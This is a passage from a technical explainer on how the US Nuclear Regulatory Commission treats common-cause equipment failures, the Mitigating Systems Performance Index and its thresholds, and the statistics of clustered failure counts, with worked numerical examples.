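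Plants have often argued that this estimate should change because a particular failure was a one-off, citing either successful tests of the redundant equipment or differences between the parts. The NRC generally accepts neither argument and illustrates its reasons with three cases based on inspection findings.

In the first case, a diesel generator failed to start during a monthly test because paint had stuck two rods in its fuel system. Workers had painted it just after the previous test but had not recently painted the other generator. In the second case, a generator began to leak oil 25 minutes into a test. Workers replacing a strainer a year earlier had left a plastic shipping plug where a metal cap belonged. The other four generators had metal caps.

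The third generator vibrated severely during a 24-hour test because the flexible rubber coupling between its engine and generator had cracked. Inspectors found similar cracks in the plant's other generators, and the plant declared a second one inoperable. Staff had seen such cracks twenty years earlier but had not recognised them as a sign of damage.

The evidence of a shared fault is much stronger in the third case, because the same damage was visible in several machines. The NRC still treats all three as potential common-cause failures because it defines the cause as a lapse in how people ran the plant: failing to check equipment after maintenance, control the purchase of parts, or correct a known problem. A plant that didn't check one generator after painting it might also fail to check the other after a different job, and the second failure could then involve a different part.

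This definition of a cause is much broader than the one the NRC used in its scram rulings, which counted the stator leak and the loose cover separately because they needed separate repairs. The difference makes sense because a scram count records what went wrong, while a risk assessment estimates what else the same lapse could have broken. The broad definition applies only to the assessment, so staff who code the database can still enter the painted generator as a single failure.

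The broad definition makes the NRC's position hard to rebut. A plant can show that nobody painted the second generator, but it can hardly show that every other maintenance job would have been properly checked. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the inspector describes the deficiency. In its guidance, the NRC prefers "inadequate test control" to a longer description that mentions tests after bearings are installed. The longer description would make it easier to argue that the failure could not have spread.

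The NRC has a better answer to the argument from successful tests. Even after the adjustment, the chance that both remaining generators will fail is less than half a percent, so they will almost always pass a test. The assessment is also meant to measure the danger the deficiency created, including outcomes the plant avoided by luck. If analysts gave credit for everything that happened to work, any event that did not damage the core would have no calculated risk.

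The adjustment is only an average, because the alpha factors combine failures from many causes, some of which spread easily and some hardly at all. If analysts enter one failed generator from a group of three, they get the same result whether the failure came from paint or from rubber that had aged in all three machines. The NRC acknowledges that the result can be too high or too low in a given case, and describes its approach as a decision about process until better methods exist.

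The NRC allows a few exceptions to its usual method. An analyst can depart from it if the components differ so much that they could not share the cause, though the NRC expects this to be extremely rare. If several valves depend on one power supply, the analyst should add that supply to the risk model instead of relying on a general shared-failure term. A plant can also receive credit for an unusual defence against shared failures, but not for common ones such as staggered tests or separate maintenance staff. The plants in the failure records already used those common defences, so further credit would count the same protection twice.

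The risk model can double-count shared failures. At some sites with several reactors, the NRC had placed the same diesel generators in two groups, one for their own reactor and one that also covered neighbouring reactors. A preliminary review found that only about 10% of common-cause failures involved similar components at more than one reactor. The agency now tells analysts to multiply the cross-reactor parameters by 0.1 until it has better estimates. The models also undercount some shared failures, because they generally leave out the chance that one fault affects similar parts, such as electrical breakers, in different systems at one reactor.

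### Separate estimates for different causes

If some causes spread more easily than others, analysts could use a different alpha factor for each. O'Connor and Mosleh propose a way to do this with two sets of numbers. For each cause i, γᵢ is the fraction of failures that it produces, and αₖ,ᵢ is the fraction of those failures that involve k components. To get the alpha factor for a particular group, the analyst adds up the products for the causes that its members could share:

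αₖ = Σ γᵢαₖ,ᵢ.

They illustrate the method with three pumps and invented data.

| Cause | Fraction of pump failures | Fraction of those that affect two pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Installation procedure | 15% | 0.7% |
| Maintenance | 35% | 3.0% |
| Environment | 50% | 5.7% |

Pumps 1 and 2 share a maintenance team and a location, so their alpha factor is 0.35 × 0.030 + 0.50 × 0.057, or about 3.9%. Pumps 1 and 3 share only an installation procedure, which gives 0.15 × 0.007, or about 0.1%. With the standard model, an analyst would use 4% for either pair, and the plant would get no credit for keeping pump 3 in another room under a different team. The method could also help assess a single failure. If poor maintenance had disabled pump 1, the analyst would use 3% as the chance that pump 2 was also affected, or 5.7% if the environment was the cause.

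In real data, the likelihood that a failure is shared varies widely by cause. For pairs of components, Wishart and colleagues report an alpha factor of 0.219 for failures caused by extreme environmental stress, compared with 0.0205 in the prior for all causes, so such failures are about ten times as likely to be shared. The reviewers argue that analysts should stop treating them as random common-cause failures and model them as consequences of the storm, debris or other event that produced them. This is reasonable as long as analysts add those consequences to the risk model. If they only removed the events from the statistics, the estimated risk would fall even though no plant had become safer.

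The same review describes serious problems with estimates for individual causes. The database allows only one cause for each event, but failures often have several. In an example from the NRC manual cited in the review, a pump failed because a steam leak made the room humid and maintenance staff had not sealed the pump's control cabinet properly. An analyst could reasonably classify this as an environmental failure or a maintenance error. Coders have also been inconsistent, sometimes giving one cause for a shared event and a different cause for the individual failures within it.

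The way analysts investigate can distort the estimates too. In the database, about 438 independent failures have an unknown cause, but only two common-cause failures do. Wishart and colleagues think it more likely that analysts look harder for a cause when several components fail, or that the reports on those events contain more information, than that unknown causes hardly ever affect several components. If so, the estimates probably overstate how often known causes lead to shared failures, because some of the single failures they produced are recorded as having an unknown cause.

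Dividing the data by cause also leaves very few events in each category. Engineers often express uncertainty with an error factor, the ratio of the 95th-percentile estimate to the median. About a quarter of the cause-specific estimates have an error factor above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. The reviewers recommend leaving out estimates above 20 and asking experts for a judgement if a risk model needs the number.

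The NRC has funded research on these methods, but it generally advises against using cause-specific alpha factors to assess events in its 2025 handbook. Analysts can use them in limited cases to check how sensitive a result is. One difficulty is that the database's categories don't match the deficiencies that inspectors identify. For example, a part may have worn out because of poor design or because of the way operators used it.

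The estimates are also limited because they start from failures that have already happened. An inspector who finds a design flaw wants to know how likely it is to disable several components, even if similar flaws have rarely caused a failure. Such a flaw could affect every component in a group and still have a low alpha factor because the records contain so few examples.

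## The Mitigating Systems Performance Index, which weights failures by risk

The NRC replaced Safety System Unavailability with the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI), which weights each failure and each hour out of service by its effect on accident risk. The MSPI is an estimate of how much a system's record over the past twelve quarters has changed the plant's core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core. Plants calculate it separately for emergency electrical power, high-pressure injection, residual heat removal, cooling water, and the backup water supply for removing heat.

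The NRC explored separate indicators for the reliability and the availability of each train before settling on one number per system. Separate indicators would have greatly increased the number of indicators, and with it the chance of at least one false alarm. A plant with 20 independent indicators, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm, would get at least one about a third of the time.

### The formula and its weights

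For each system,

MSPI = UAI + URI,

where UAI is the unavailability index and URI is the unreliability index:

UAI = Σ B × (UA − UA₀), added over the system's trains,

URI = Σ B × (UR − UR₀), added over its monitored pumps, valves and other active components.

UA is the fraction of the reactor's operating hours during which a train was out of service. UR is the estimated probability that a component will fail when needed. UA₀ and UR₀ are baseline values, so a plant that does better than its baseline can have a negative index. B is the risk weight.

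The weight is called the Birnbaum importance. It is the amount by which the core damage frequency rises for each unit of increase in the probability that the equipment is not working. Plants calculate it from another measure, the Fussell-Vesely importance (FV), which is the fraction of the core damage frequency that comes from accident sequences in which that equipment fails:

B = core damage frequency × FV / p,

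where p is the probability of failure in the plant's risk model. Dividing by p matters because a very reliable pump appears in few accident sequences and has a low FV, even if losing it would be disastrous.

The figures below are in millionths per year, so an index of 1 means one additional core damage accident per million years of reactor operation. Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is 40, and 1% of it comes from sequences in which a certain pump fails to start. If the risk model gives that pump a 0.2% chance of failing to start, its weight is 40 × 0.01 / 0.002 = 200.

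Under the seventh revision of NEI's guideline, a system is Green up to 1, White above 1 and up to 10, Yellow above 10 and up to 100, and Red above 100. A separate limit on the number of failures can turn a Green system White.

A single failure normally raises both parts of the index, because it is evidence that the equipment is less reliable and because the repair takes time. Counting both is reasonable, since often failing and often being under repair are different problems for a pump. Plants count downtime only from when they discover the failure, because the index already includes the failure itself.

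Plants also record downtime by train, not by component. If a pump and a valve in the same train are out of service for the same ten hours, the train is unavailable for ten hours, but adding the two components' downtimes would give twenty.

### One system with numbers

Suppose a system has two identical pump trains, each with a weight of 200. In the past three years, one train was out of service for 300 of 25,000 operating hours, or 1.2%, against a baseline of 1.0%. The excess of 0.2 percentage points adds 200 × 0.002 = 0.4 to the index. The other train was at its baseline, so it adds nothing.

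To estimate the pumps' chance of failing to start, plants combine their own record with a weak prior based on industry experience. The NRC's proposed prior for standby motor-driven pumps is equivalent to about half a failure in 261 demands, or 0.19%, which is also the baseline. After N failures in D demands, the estimate is

(0.497 + N) / (0.497 + 261 + D).

If every other kind of failure stays at its baseline, the results are as follows.

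| Failures to start | Estimated chance of failing to start | Unreliability part | Unavailability part | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% | −0.18 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.44% | 0.99 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.73% | 2.16 | 0.40 | 2.56 |

One failure is therefore enough to take this system from Green to White, before any of the adjustments described below.

The plant pools the two pumps' records and applies the same estimate to each, so a failure of one pump raises the estimated unreliability of both. If engineers had estimated the pumps separately, with 40 demands each, one failure would have given an unreliability part of 0.56 instead of 0.99. Pooling makes sense for identical pumps that the same people maintain, but less sense if the failure had a cause specific to one pump.

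### Cooling water and the systems that depend on it

Cooling water now has its own index, and plants no longer count its failures against the systems it serves. NEI's *Mitigating Systems Cornerstone* (2002), the draft that plants used to test the index, already had this rule. In the earlier example, a 400-hour cooling-water outage pushed three other systems over their thresholds. Under the new index, the plant would enter those 400 hours once, as 1.6% unavailability of the cooling-water system.

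The weight accounts for the effect on the other systems. If losing cooling water disables four safety systems, the weight is high because many accident sequences in the risk model begin with or include that loss. With a weight of 500, the outage would add 500 × 0.016 = 8 to the cooling-water index, which is in the upper part of the White band. The NRC would see one degraded system instead of three, and the index would still reflect how much depended on cooling water.

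This requires a clear boundary between systems. The 2002 draft assigned the last active valve on a cooling-water line to the system that received the water, so the plant did not count it again under cooling water. But the draft still required some repeated counting. Plants had to include a shared component's unavailability in every system that shared it, and count components that connect two reactors in the figures for both.

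The index can miss support-system failures that the old indicators double-counted. Plants monitor cooling water as a support system, but not instrument air, direct-current power or room cooling, which have no index of their own. Under the seventh revision, if one of these fails outside a monitored system's boundary, it doesn't count as a failure or an outage of that system. A loss of instrument air that disabled three systems might therefore not affect any index, and the NRC would have to rely on inspectors to assess it.

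The weight for cooling water also has to include the accidents that losing cooling water can start. About two thirds of the plants in the trial had risk models that calculated this contribution directly. The others entered a fixed frequency for the loss of cooling water, so the weights of individual pumps and valves did not reflect their part in causing that loss. The NRC reported that including the contribution changed some components' importance by less than 1% and others' by as much as a factor of ten. It recommended that every plant include it, either by extending its model or by using a correction that tended to overstate the contribution slightly. NEI (2005) later replaced that correction with a more accurate one, which it said might be necessary for cooling-water systems close to the White threshold.

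### The allowance for common-cause failures

In the 2002 draft, NEI left common-cause failures to inspectors, along with failures of passive parts such as pipes. The NRC's research staff agreed that inspectors should assess actual failures of both kinds. But they objected to leaving common-cause failures out of the weights, because if pumps become less reliable in general, they probably also become more likely to fail together.

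In the earlier beta-factor example, the two pumps share a tenth of their failures. If each pump's failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the chance of losing both through separate failures rises by 0.00024, while the chance of losing both through a shared failure rises by 0.001. An index based only on separate failures would therefore leave out four fifths of the total increase.

The NRC proposed applying a multiplier to each component's weight to account for common-cause failures. The multiplier depends on how redundant the system is and how strongly its components' failures are coupled. In the staff's sensitivity studies, it increased the unreliability part of the index by as little as 5% for some systems with two redundant components, and by about a factor of ten for some with four. At one pilot plant, the indicator for a highly redundant system would have turned White only after more than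 30 failures without the multiplier, but after five or six with it.

Staff at the pilot plants tried the method at a workshop in August 2003 and had trouble extracting the necessary numbers, because some risk models linked pumps, motors and breakers in complicated ways. The NRC therefore offered generic multipliers as an alternative. In a September 2005 draft, NEI (2005) asked plants to list a common-cause adjustment factor with the data for each monitored component.

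The seventh revision of the guideline lists these multipliers in a table, including values that NEI had changed for particular plants such as Browns Ferry and Point Beach. The eighth and current revision includes a ruling on common-cause values for Watts Bar Unit 2, according to the NRC's archive, so plants apparently still use the multipliers.

The multiplier allows for possible shared failures, and it is the same whether or not a particular failure had a shared cause. Suppose the same bad grease stops both pumps in the worked example. If the plant entered two failures, the estimated failure rate would rise as if they had separate causes, and the multiplier would then add more for shared failures. The NRC would be counting the grease twice as evidence about the pumps' reliability. Entering only one failure would avoid that, but the index would not show that the plant had lost both pumps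 at once. Assessing the event through inspection is better than either option, provided inspectors find out about it promptly.

### The frontstop, which limits the effect of one failure

Even a plant with normal equipment will have an occasional failure, so an index that turns White after one failure will often give a false alarm. In the trial, 17% of the pilot plants' systems had at least one kind of component failure that could turn the index White by itself, and the share rose to 24% after the staff accounted for common-cause failures.

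NEI's *Methodologies for Computing the Unavailability Index, the Unreliability Index* (2002), the draft's technical appendix, included a test for whether the index suited a system. If a single failure would add more than 1 to the index, the index was "invalid" for that system and inspectors had to assess the system instead. The test would have excluded some of the most important systems, because a single failure adds more to the index where the risk weight is high.

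The NRC proposed a "frontstop" so that these systems could stay in the index. It limits the contribution of the most risk-significant failure in the past three years to 0.5 when the plant decides whether a system is Green or White. Repair time and other failures still count in full.

There were two reasons for choosing 0.5. The limit had to be below 1 so that one failure couldn't turn a system White, but at least 0.5 so that two serious failures could. NRC guidance also already used this value for requests to keep equipment out of service for longer, treating an added core damage probability below 0.5 millionths as small. With a limit of 0.5 on the failure, a plant at its baseline has another 0.5 available for the repair, so it won't turn White merely because it used repair time that the NRC had approved.

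In the worked example, each failure to start adds 1.17, but the frontstop limits the contribution of one failure to 0.50. After one failure, the total is −0.18 + 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.72, so the system stays Green. A second failure raises the total to 1.89 even with the frontstop, so the system turns White. The plant then removes the frontstop and reports the full 2.56.

The NRC gives three cases of its own, in which each failure of an auxiliary feedwater pump adds 4:

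- One pump fails, and downtime adds 0.3. The index would be 4.3 without the frontstop, but it is 0.8 with it, so the system is Green.
- Two pump failures, a minor valve failure and some downtime bring the total to 8.5. The index would be about 5 with the frontstop. Because this is White either way, the plant reports 8.5.
- Three pump failures and some downtime bring the total to 12.4. The frontstop does not apply to the Yellow threshold, so the system is Yellow.

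The reported index can therefore jump when the limit stops applying. For the same pump, a second failure can take it from below 1 to above 8. On a graph, this would look like a sudden collapse in performance, although the two failures were equally serious and the first had already happened.

The staff considered other solutions, including a statistical prior that allows for two possible states, normal and degraded. This prior worked well in early tests, both for systems that were too sensitive and for those that were not sensitive enough. The staff did not adopt it because it needed more data and would have been harder to explain.

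### The backstop, which catches many failures of low computed risk

The opposite problem occurs when the weight is small. If the pumps in the worked example had a tenth of their weight and no extra downtime, the system would not turn White until the ninth failure in 80 starts. At the baseline rate, a plant would expect about 0.15 failures in that many starts.

A plant with nine pump failures probably has a problem even if the pumps have little importance in the risk model. The people who maintain them may also maintain more important equipment, or the weakness behind the failures may have made shared failures more likely than the model's estimate. The NRC therefore proposed a "backstop", a limit on the number of failures among similar components in one system. A system that reaches the limit is rated White regardless of the calculated risk.

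The staff based the limit on how unlikely a failure count would be in a normal system. They wanted a low chance of flagging a normal system, and they also wanted nearly all flagged systems to be degraded. The second requirement is harder to meet because most systems are normal. Suppose 950 normal systems average two failures each in three years, and 50 degraded systems average eight. If failures are independent, a limit of seven would flag about 34 degraded systems and four normal ones. A limit of eight would flag about 27 degraded systems and one normal one, avoiding about three false alarms but missing about seven more degraded systems.

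The NRC worked out fixed limits for each type of component and a variable limit that rises with the expected number of failures. It strongly preferred the variable limit because plants differ in how many components they have and how often they test them. In the seventh revision, the variable limit became the "component performance limit", which each plant calculates from its own demands and running hours. This limit affects only the boundary between Green and White, so exceeding it cannot turn a system Yellow, no matter how many low-risk failures occur.

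The backstop was meant for rare use, and the staff's simulations suggested that systems would seldom reach it before the calculated risk turned them White. But if failures accumulated, every type of component in about a third of the 100 trial systems would have reached its failure limit before its failures raised the calculated risk to White. The proportion fell to a fifth after the staff included common cause. Residual heat removal was the system most likely to need a large number of failures to reach White this way. It usually has little effect on risk while a reactor is at power, and the index leaves out the risk during shutdown.

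### The trial with 20 reactor units

Twenty units tried the index from September 2002 to February 2003, and the NRC analysed the results over the following months. The units covered a range of ages and designs, though none came from the manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox. Plants submitted monthly data going back three years, and the NRC checked the calculations, compared the failures with an industry database and ran its own risk models alongside the plants'.

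The NRC found several kinds of clerical double-counting in these data. One plant appeared to have entered a single failure in every quarter for three years, so it was counted twelve times. Another appeared to have entered diesel generator failures under two failure modes. Other plants added up the demands on several components and reported the total for each one. Weighting by risk does not prevent such errors, and one failure entered twelve times would probably change the colour rating of any important system. Most plants corrected their figures before the trial ended.

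The baseline also needed changing. The NRC had meant to compare plants with the industry's performance in 1995–1997, but the failure rates in the draft came from the 1970s, 1980s and early 1990s. At those rates, the pilot plants would have had about 177 failures in the three years to June 2002, but they had only 72. Plants would have received credit for beating a standard the industry had long since surpassed. The NRC proposed using rates from 1999–2001, which predicted 83.5 failures.

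The NRC compared the index with the existing methods by examining all 77 component failures identified in the trial. For each failure, it looked at the effect on the new index, the colour of the old unavailability indicator and any inspection finding. It concluded that the new index consistently measured a system's overall performance better, and that it minimised both false alarms and missed problems.

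That conclusion is plausible given the known faults of the old indicators, but the comparison can't establish how often the index is wrong, because nobody had an independent record of which plants had become worse. An inspection finding is also an imperfect benchmark, because it rates one deficiency while the index combines three years of failures and downtime. Although the NRC called the study an independent verification of the plants' results, the office that carried it out had developed the index.

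### When several things get worse together

The index has a mathematical weakness that matters for shared faults. It estimates the effect of each change as if everything else had stayed the same, and then adds the effects up. For an accident that requires two failures with probabilities x and y, the true change is

yΔx + xΔy + ΔxΔy,

and the index leaves out the last term. If both probabilities rise by 10%, the index gives an increase of 20% when the true figure is 21%. But if both triple, the chance of the accident becomes nine times as high, an increase of 800%, and the index gives only 400%. The error grows with redundancy. If three diesel generators must all fail and each becomes twice as likely to do so, the true increase is 700% and the index gives 300%.

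The index is therefore least accurate when several redundant components deteriorate at once, as tends to happen with a shared fault such as poor maintenance. The NRC called this the cohort effect. To test it, NRC staff used a risk model in which they raised the probability that a turbine-driven pump and the diesel generators would fail to start. For moderate changes, the combined effect was close to the sum of the separate effects. The staff judged that the error would seldom be serious, partly because large changes in several components at once are rare. They also argued that by the time the error became large, the index would already be high enough to attract attention.

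The second argument is reasonable for components in the same system, because their effects add up in one index, but it is weaker for components in different systems. If poor maintenance raises the indices for the diesel generators and for auxiliary feedwater to 0.8 each, both systems are Green even though the simple total is 1.6. Neither index includes the extra risk from having both systems in poor condition at once.

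The common-cause multiplier reduces the error from adding up effects within a system. In the beta-factor model, the chance of a shared failure rises in direct proportion to the failure rate, so addition is accurate for that part. When the two pumps' failure rate doubled from 1% to 2% in the example, the chance of losing both rose by 0.00124. A linear estimate that includes shared failures gives 0.00116, or 6% too low.

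### Dependence on each plant's risk model

Because the weights come from each plant's own risk model, two plants with the same equipment and the same failures can get different colours. Some of that variation is desirable, because a pump matters less at a plant with three other ways to supply the water. But a plant's analysts can also lower the pump's weight by making overly optimistic assumptions about those alternatives.

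This was the main worry Parry (2004) described from the NRC's side in *Recommendations of the MSPI PRA Quality Task Group*. His group of three NRC members and two industry members looked for modelling choices that could artificially reduce a system's importance. For example, high-pressure injection at a boiling-water reactor has a lower weight if analysts assume operators could use the fire-fighting water supply instead. The weight of the diesel generators depends on how quickly analysts expect outside power to return, how long the batteries last and whether operators could connect a neighbouring reactor's supply. That last assumption depends mostly on an estimate of human error.

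Parry's group also noted that simpler estimates of the most critical human errors would make the index more sensitive, so it would take fewer failures to change its colour. A plant that spends money on a detailed analysis may get a more tolerant index. The detailed analysis may well be more accurate, but plants have little reason to look as hard for mistakes that make the weight too low as for those that make it too high. The group recommended that plants resolve the important criticisms from outside reviewers, and that the NRC audit a model if its weights looked unusual compared with those of similar plants.

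In the trial, the NRC found that its own models and the plants' models produced comparable colours, and that index values above 0.1 generally agreed within a factor of three. Among the 11 plant models, it identified only three differences that could have a large effect on the results. However, the NRC had first revised its models to resolve differences with the plants'. To match the plant's model, several of the revised models included assumptions that the NRC's own modelling rules did not allow. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would have been.

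Near a threshold, a factor of three can also change a system's colour. In the worked example, the index was 2.56 after two failures. Dividing every weight by three would reduce it to 0.85 and make the system Green. The colours agreed in the trial partly because many systems were far from White. Only 39 of the 100 had an index above zero.

The rules limit how plants can use their models. When a plant approves a new version, the new weights apply from the following quarter, and the plant must describe the changes in its report to the NRC. A panel of industry and NRC experts makes binding decisions in disputes about whether a model is good enough. The same failures can still produce a different colour after a legitimate revision, even if the equipment hasn't changed. Mistakes in a model can also affect the index, and the NRC's archive lists a 2016 question about such an error at the Cook plant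 in Michigan.

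## How clustered events change the chance of crossing a threshold

The NRC set its limits on failure counts based on how often a normal system would reach them by chance. A small example shows how much that probability depends on whether failures arrive separately or in clusters.

Suppose an indicator averages 0.5 recorded events per period, and a regulator has to act when there are three or more in one period. If the events are independent and occur at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k events is

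e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!,

where μ is the average. With μ = 0.5, the chances of zero, one and two events are 60.7%, 30.3% and 7.6%. That leaves about 1.4% for three or more.

If staff record every fault three times and the average is still 0.5 records per period, faults average one sixth per period, and a single fault is enough to reach the threshold. The chance of at least one fault is 1 − e^(−1/6), or about 15%. Among 100 plants with normal performance, the regulator would have to respond to about 15 each period instead of one or two.

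The clustered indicator also has no records in 85% of periods, compared with 61% when events are independent. The chance of six such periods in a row is 37% for a plant with clustered events and 5% for one with independent events. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of improvement when events are clustered.

### Why the threshold has to change with the count

The regulator can correct for clustering by counting faults instead of records. If it leaves the threshold at three, however, the chance of crossing it falls to about 0.07%. Even if faults become six times as frequent, averaging one per period, the chance is only about 8%, so the change removes most of the true alarms along with the false ones.

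| What the regulator counts | Threshold | Chance of crossing, normal plant | Chance if faults are six times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent events, one record each | 3 | 1.4% | 58% |
| Records, three for each fault | 3 | 15% | 63% |
| Faults | 3 | 0.07% | 8% |
| Faults | 2 | 1.2% | 26% |

Lowering the threshold to two faults brings the false-alarm rate back to about what it was when events were independent. The chance of detecting the deterioration is still less than half what it was then, because the plant now produces a third as many independent events to judge it by.

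Counting faults over several periods helps distinguish the deteriorated plant from a normal one. Over four periods, a rule of acting on two faults in any one period would flag a normal plant 4.9% of the time and the deteriorated plant 71% of the time. Acting on three faults in total over the four periods would change those figures to 3.0% and 76%, although the regulator might have to wait longer for a result.

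This matters in practice because regulators often derive thresholds from past counts. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, an overview by a US advocacy group, the NRC set the boundaries between Green and White so that 95% of reactors in historical data were on the better, Green side, and based the higher boundaries largely on risk. If a regulator later merges records that used to count separately, a boundary derived from past counts becomes too lenient. The regulator would need to recount the old data under the new rule and recalculate the 95% boundary.

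The new baseline may rest on very few events. A plant with one sixth of a fault per period would have about four faults in 24 periods. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate then runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.43 per period, so a threshold of two faults could have a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.1% to 7%. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* concerns a method that keeps a running total of the excess over the normal rate, and covers ways to adjust its alarm limit for an uncertain baseline, including when every baseline count is zero.

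### The compound Poisson model

Real faults don't all produce the same number of records. The compound Poisson model allows for this by treating the count as a sum:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + … + C_F,

where F is the number of faults, which follows a Poisson distribution with average λ, and each C is the number of records that one fault produces. The model assumes that faults are independent of each other, even though the records are not. The average count is λE(C), where E means the average value.

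The variance, which measures how widely counts spread around their average, has two parts. The number of records per fault varies, which contributes λVar(C), and the number of faults varies, which contributes λE(C)². Together they make λE(C²), so

variance / mean = E(C²) / E(C).

The ratio is 1 if every fault produces one record and 3 if every fault produces three. Uneven cluster sizes raise it further. If half the faults produce one record and half produce five, the average is still three per fault, but the ratio is 13/3, or about 4.3.

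Even light clustering can make crossing a threshold much more likely. Suppose 90% of faults produce one record and 10% produce three, with an average of 0.5 records per period. The variance-to-mean ratio is only 1.5, but the chance of reaching three records in a period is 4.7%, more than three times the chance if records were independent with the same average.

The ratio alone doesn't determine that chance. If five faults in six produce one record each and the sixth produces five, the ratio is 3, the same as when every fault produces three records. The chance of crossing the threshold is about 5% in the first case and 15% in the second. When counts are this small, an analyst needs the cluster sizes because adjusting for the extra variance isn't enough.

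The variance is more useful when counts are larger. *Early detection of new pandemic waves* (Cildoz, Gaston and colleagues, 2024) used the compound Poisson model to monitor COVID-19 in the Spanish region of Navarre. Because infections cluster in households, the model treated each infected household as one event that produces several cases. During a stable period in autumn 2021, the region averaged 19.93 new cases a day per 100,000 people. Public health officials estimated that people caught 40% of infections at home, which implied 11.96 newly infected households a day with an average of 1.67 cases each.

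The researchers used data on household sizes to estimate E(C²) at 3.32, so the variance was about twice the mean (3.32/1.67). They set their alert limits three standard deviations from the average, about 41% wider than for independent cases. With the narrower limits, ordinary variation would have crossed the upper limit about 1.7% of the time instead of 0.13%, if the index roughly follows a normal distribution.

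Each case in Navarre was a real infection, so it made sense to keep counting people and change the limits instead of merging cases. The system gave its first alert on 17 October, while the standard 14-day case rate did not reach its first alert level until 5 November. The earlier alert is weak evidence for the household correction itself, because a wider limit alone can only delay an alert, and the new index also gave more weight to recent days and compared the region with its own recent average.

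### Testing past data for clustering

An analyst who doesn't know the cluster sizes can still look for signs of clustering in past counts. The usual test, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1950, compares the variance with the mean. For counts y₁ to yₙ with average ȳ, the analyst calculates

D = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / ȳ.

If the counts come from one Poisson distribution, D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, so it should be near n − 1.

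If 12 records fall in 24 periods, with three in each of four periods and none in the rest, D is 60. By chance alone, D would exceed 35.2 only 5% of the time, so this is strong evidence of clustering. If instead one period has three records, one has two, seven have one and fifteen have none, D is 28 and the test does not detect clustering. Yet light clustering, with one fault in ten recorded three times, could easily produce these counts, and it more than triples the chance of a false alarm. The approximation is also rough when the average count is below one, so simulating the Poisson counts is safer.

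The plant may have run for more hours in some periods than in others, so the expected count may differ between periods. *Evaluating Aggregated Relational Data Models with Simple Diagnostics* (2026) applies a version of the test that compares each count with its own expected value, using a survey in Ukraine about how many people respondents knew in various groups. Counts for some groups, such as people named Pavlo, fitted the Poisson distribution fairly well, while counts for others varied far more. Safety indicators could differ in the same way, so an analyst should test each one separately.

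Events can be dependent even when their counts show no excess variance. *Stationary birth-death processes generating inflation-deflation distributions* (2026) gives five distributions that all have a mean and variance of 2, only one of which is Poisson. In *A note on goodness of fit testing for the Poisson distribution*, Khurodze and Roberts (2025) measured the power of a rescaled version of Fisher's test by simulating 5,000 datasets for each of nine alternatives to the Poisson distribution. The test did better than more general tests against the two standard alternatives, in which the variance differs from the mean. It had little power against the other seven, whose means and variances were equal or nearly so. A safety indicator's counts could also have a variance close to their mean if shared faults cluster the records while a regular maintenance schedule spaces the faults more evenly than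 chance would.

Excess variance can have causes other than repeated counting. A plant whose fault rate doubles halfway through the record will also have a high variance-to-mean ratio. To tell the difference, an analyst can merge the records that investigators trace to the same fault and recalculate the ratio. In the example with four clusters of three, merging reduces the ratio from 2.6 to 0.9, so repeated records explain the excess. If the ratio had stayed high, the analyst would need to look for changes in the fault rate.

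Hospital regulators have to deal with excess variance when comparing death rates. Spiegelhalter (2005), in *Handling over-dispersion of performance indicators*, warned that ignoring it could lead regulators to wrongly class many institutions as abnormal. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, compared three methods on heart-surgery data from 41 hospitals in England and Wales. The simplest method, which assumes that every hospital has the same true death rate, flagged several more hospitals without a correction for excess variance than with one. With the correction, the three methods together identified three unusual hospitals but agreed on only one.

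The correction multiplies the expected variance by a factor estimated from the data. A factor of four makes the limits twice as wide. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care from 2013 to 2023, found a factor above 1 and widened its outer limits in every year. The researchers reduced the influence of extreme values before estimating the factor, because otherwise a few very bad units could widen the limits enough to fall inside them.

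This can still over-correct, because the calculation treats all the remaining excess variance as acceptable, whatever caused it. If a third of hospitals share a dangerous practice, their higher death rates increase the factor and make each of them look more normal.

### How many independent observations a correlated set is worth

Sometimes a regulator has several measurements of the same thing instead of a count of events. Suppose ten inspectors each estimate a system's reliability. If they all read the same flawed maintenance report, their errors will tend to go in the same direction.

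Let each of m estimates have variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum includes m individual variances and m(m − 1) shared terms of size ρσ². The variance of their average is therefore

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The expression in square brackets is the variance inflation, the amount by which correlation increases the variance of the average. The effective number, which is how many independent estimates would give the same precision, is

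m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With a correlation ρ of 0.2, ten inspectors count as 3.6 independent ones and a hundred count as 4.8. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is five. Going from ten inspectors to a hundred adds only about 1.2 to the effective number. One more inspector who hasn't read the report would add 1, almost as much, if the regulator gave that independent estimate enough weight. If ρ is 1, any number of estimates counts as one, as with three records of a single fault.

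Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* for sources whose errors are jointly normal. The same inflation factor appears in the count of failures among m components if each batch has its own chance of failure, as Khurodze and Roberts note for the beta-binomial distribution. In that case, ρ measures how much more alike components from the same batch are than components from different batches.

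If some pairs of estimates are more closely correlated than others, the analyst can use the average correlation over all pairs, provided each estimate has the same variance and weight. For example, two groups of five identical estimates, with no correlation between the groups, have an average correlation of 4/9. The formula then correctly gives an effective number of two. However, the formula applies only to the precision of an average, so it can't replace the compound Poisson calculation for estimating how often a count will reach three.

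### Four ways to report a shared fault

A regulator can count records, count causes, weight the causes by severity, or report both records and causes. The choice matters most when one fault disables several protections at once. Suppose a plant has four protections, any one of which can prevent an accident, and each independently fails on one demand in ten. The chance that all four fail is 0.0001.

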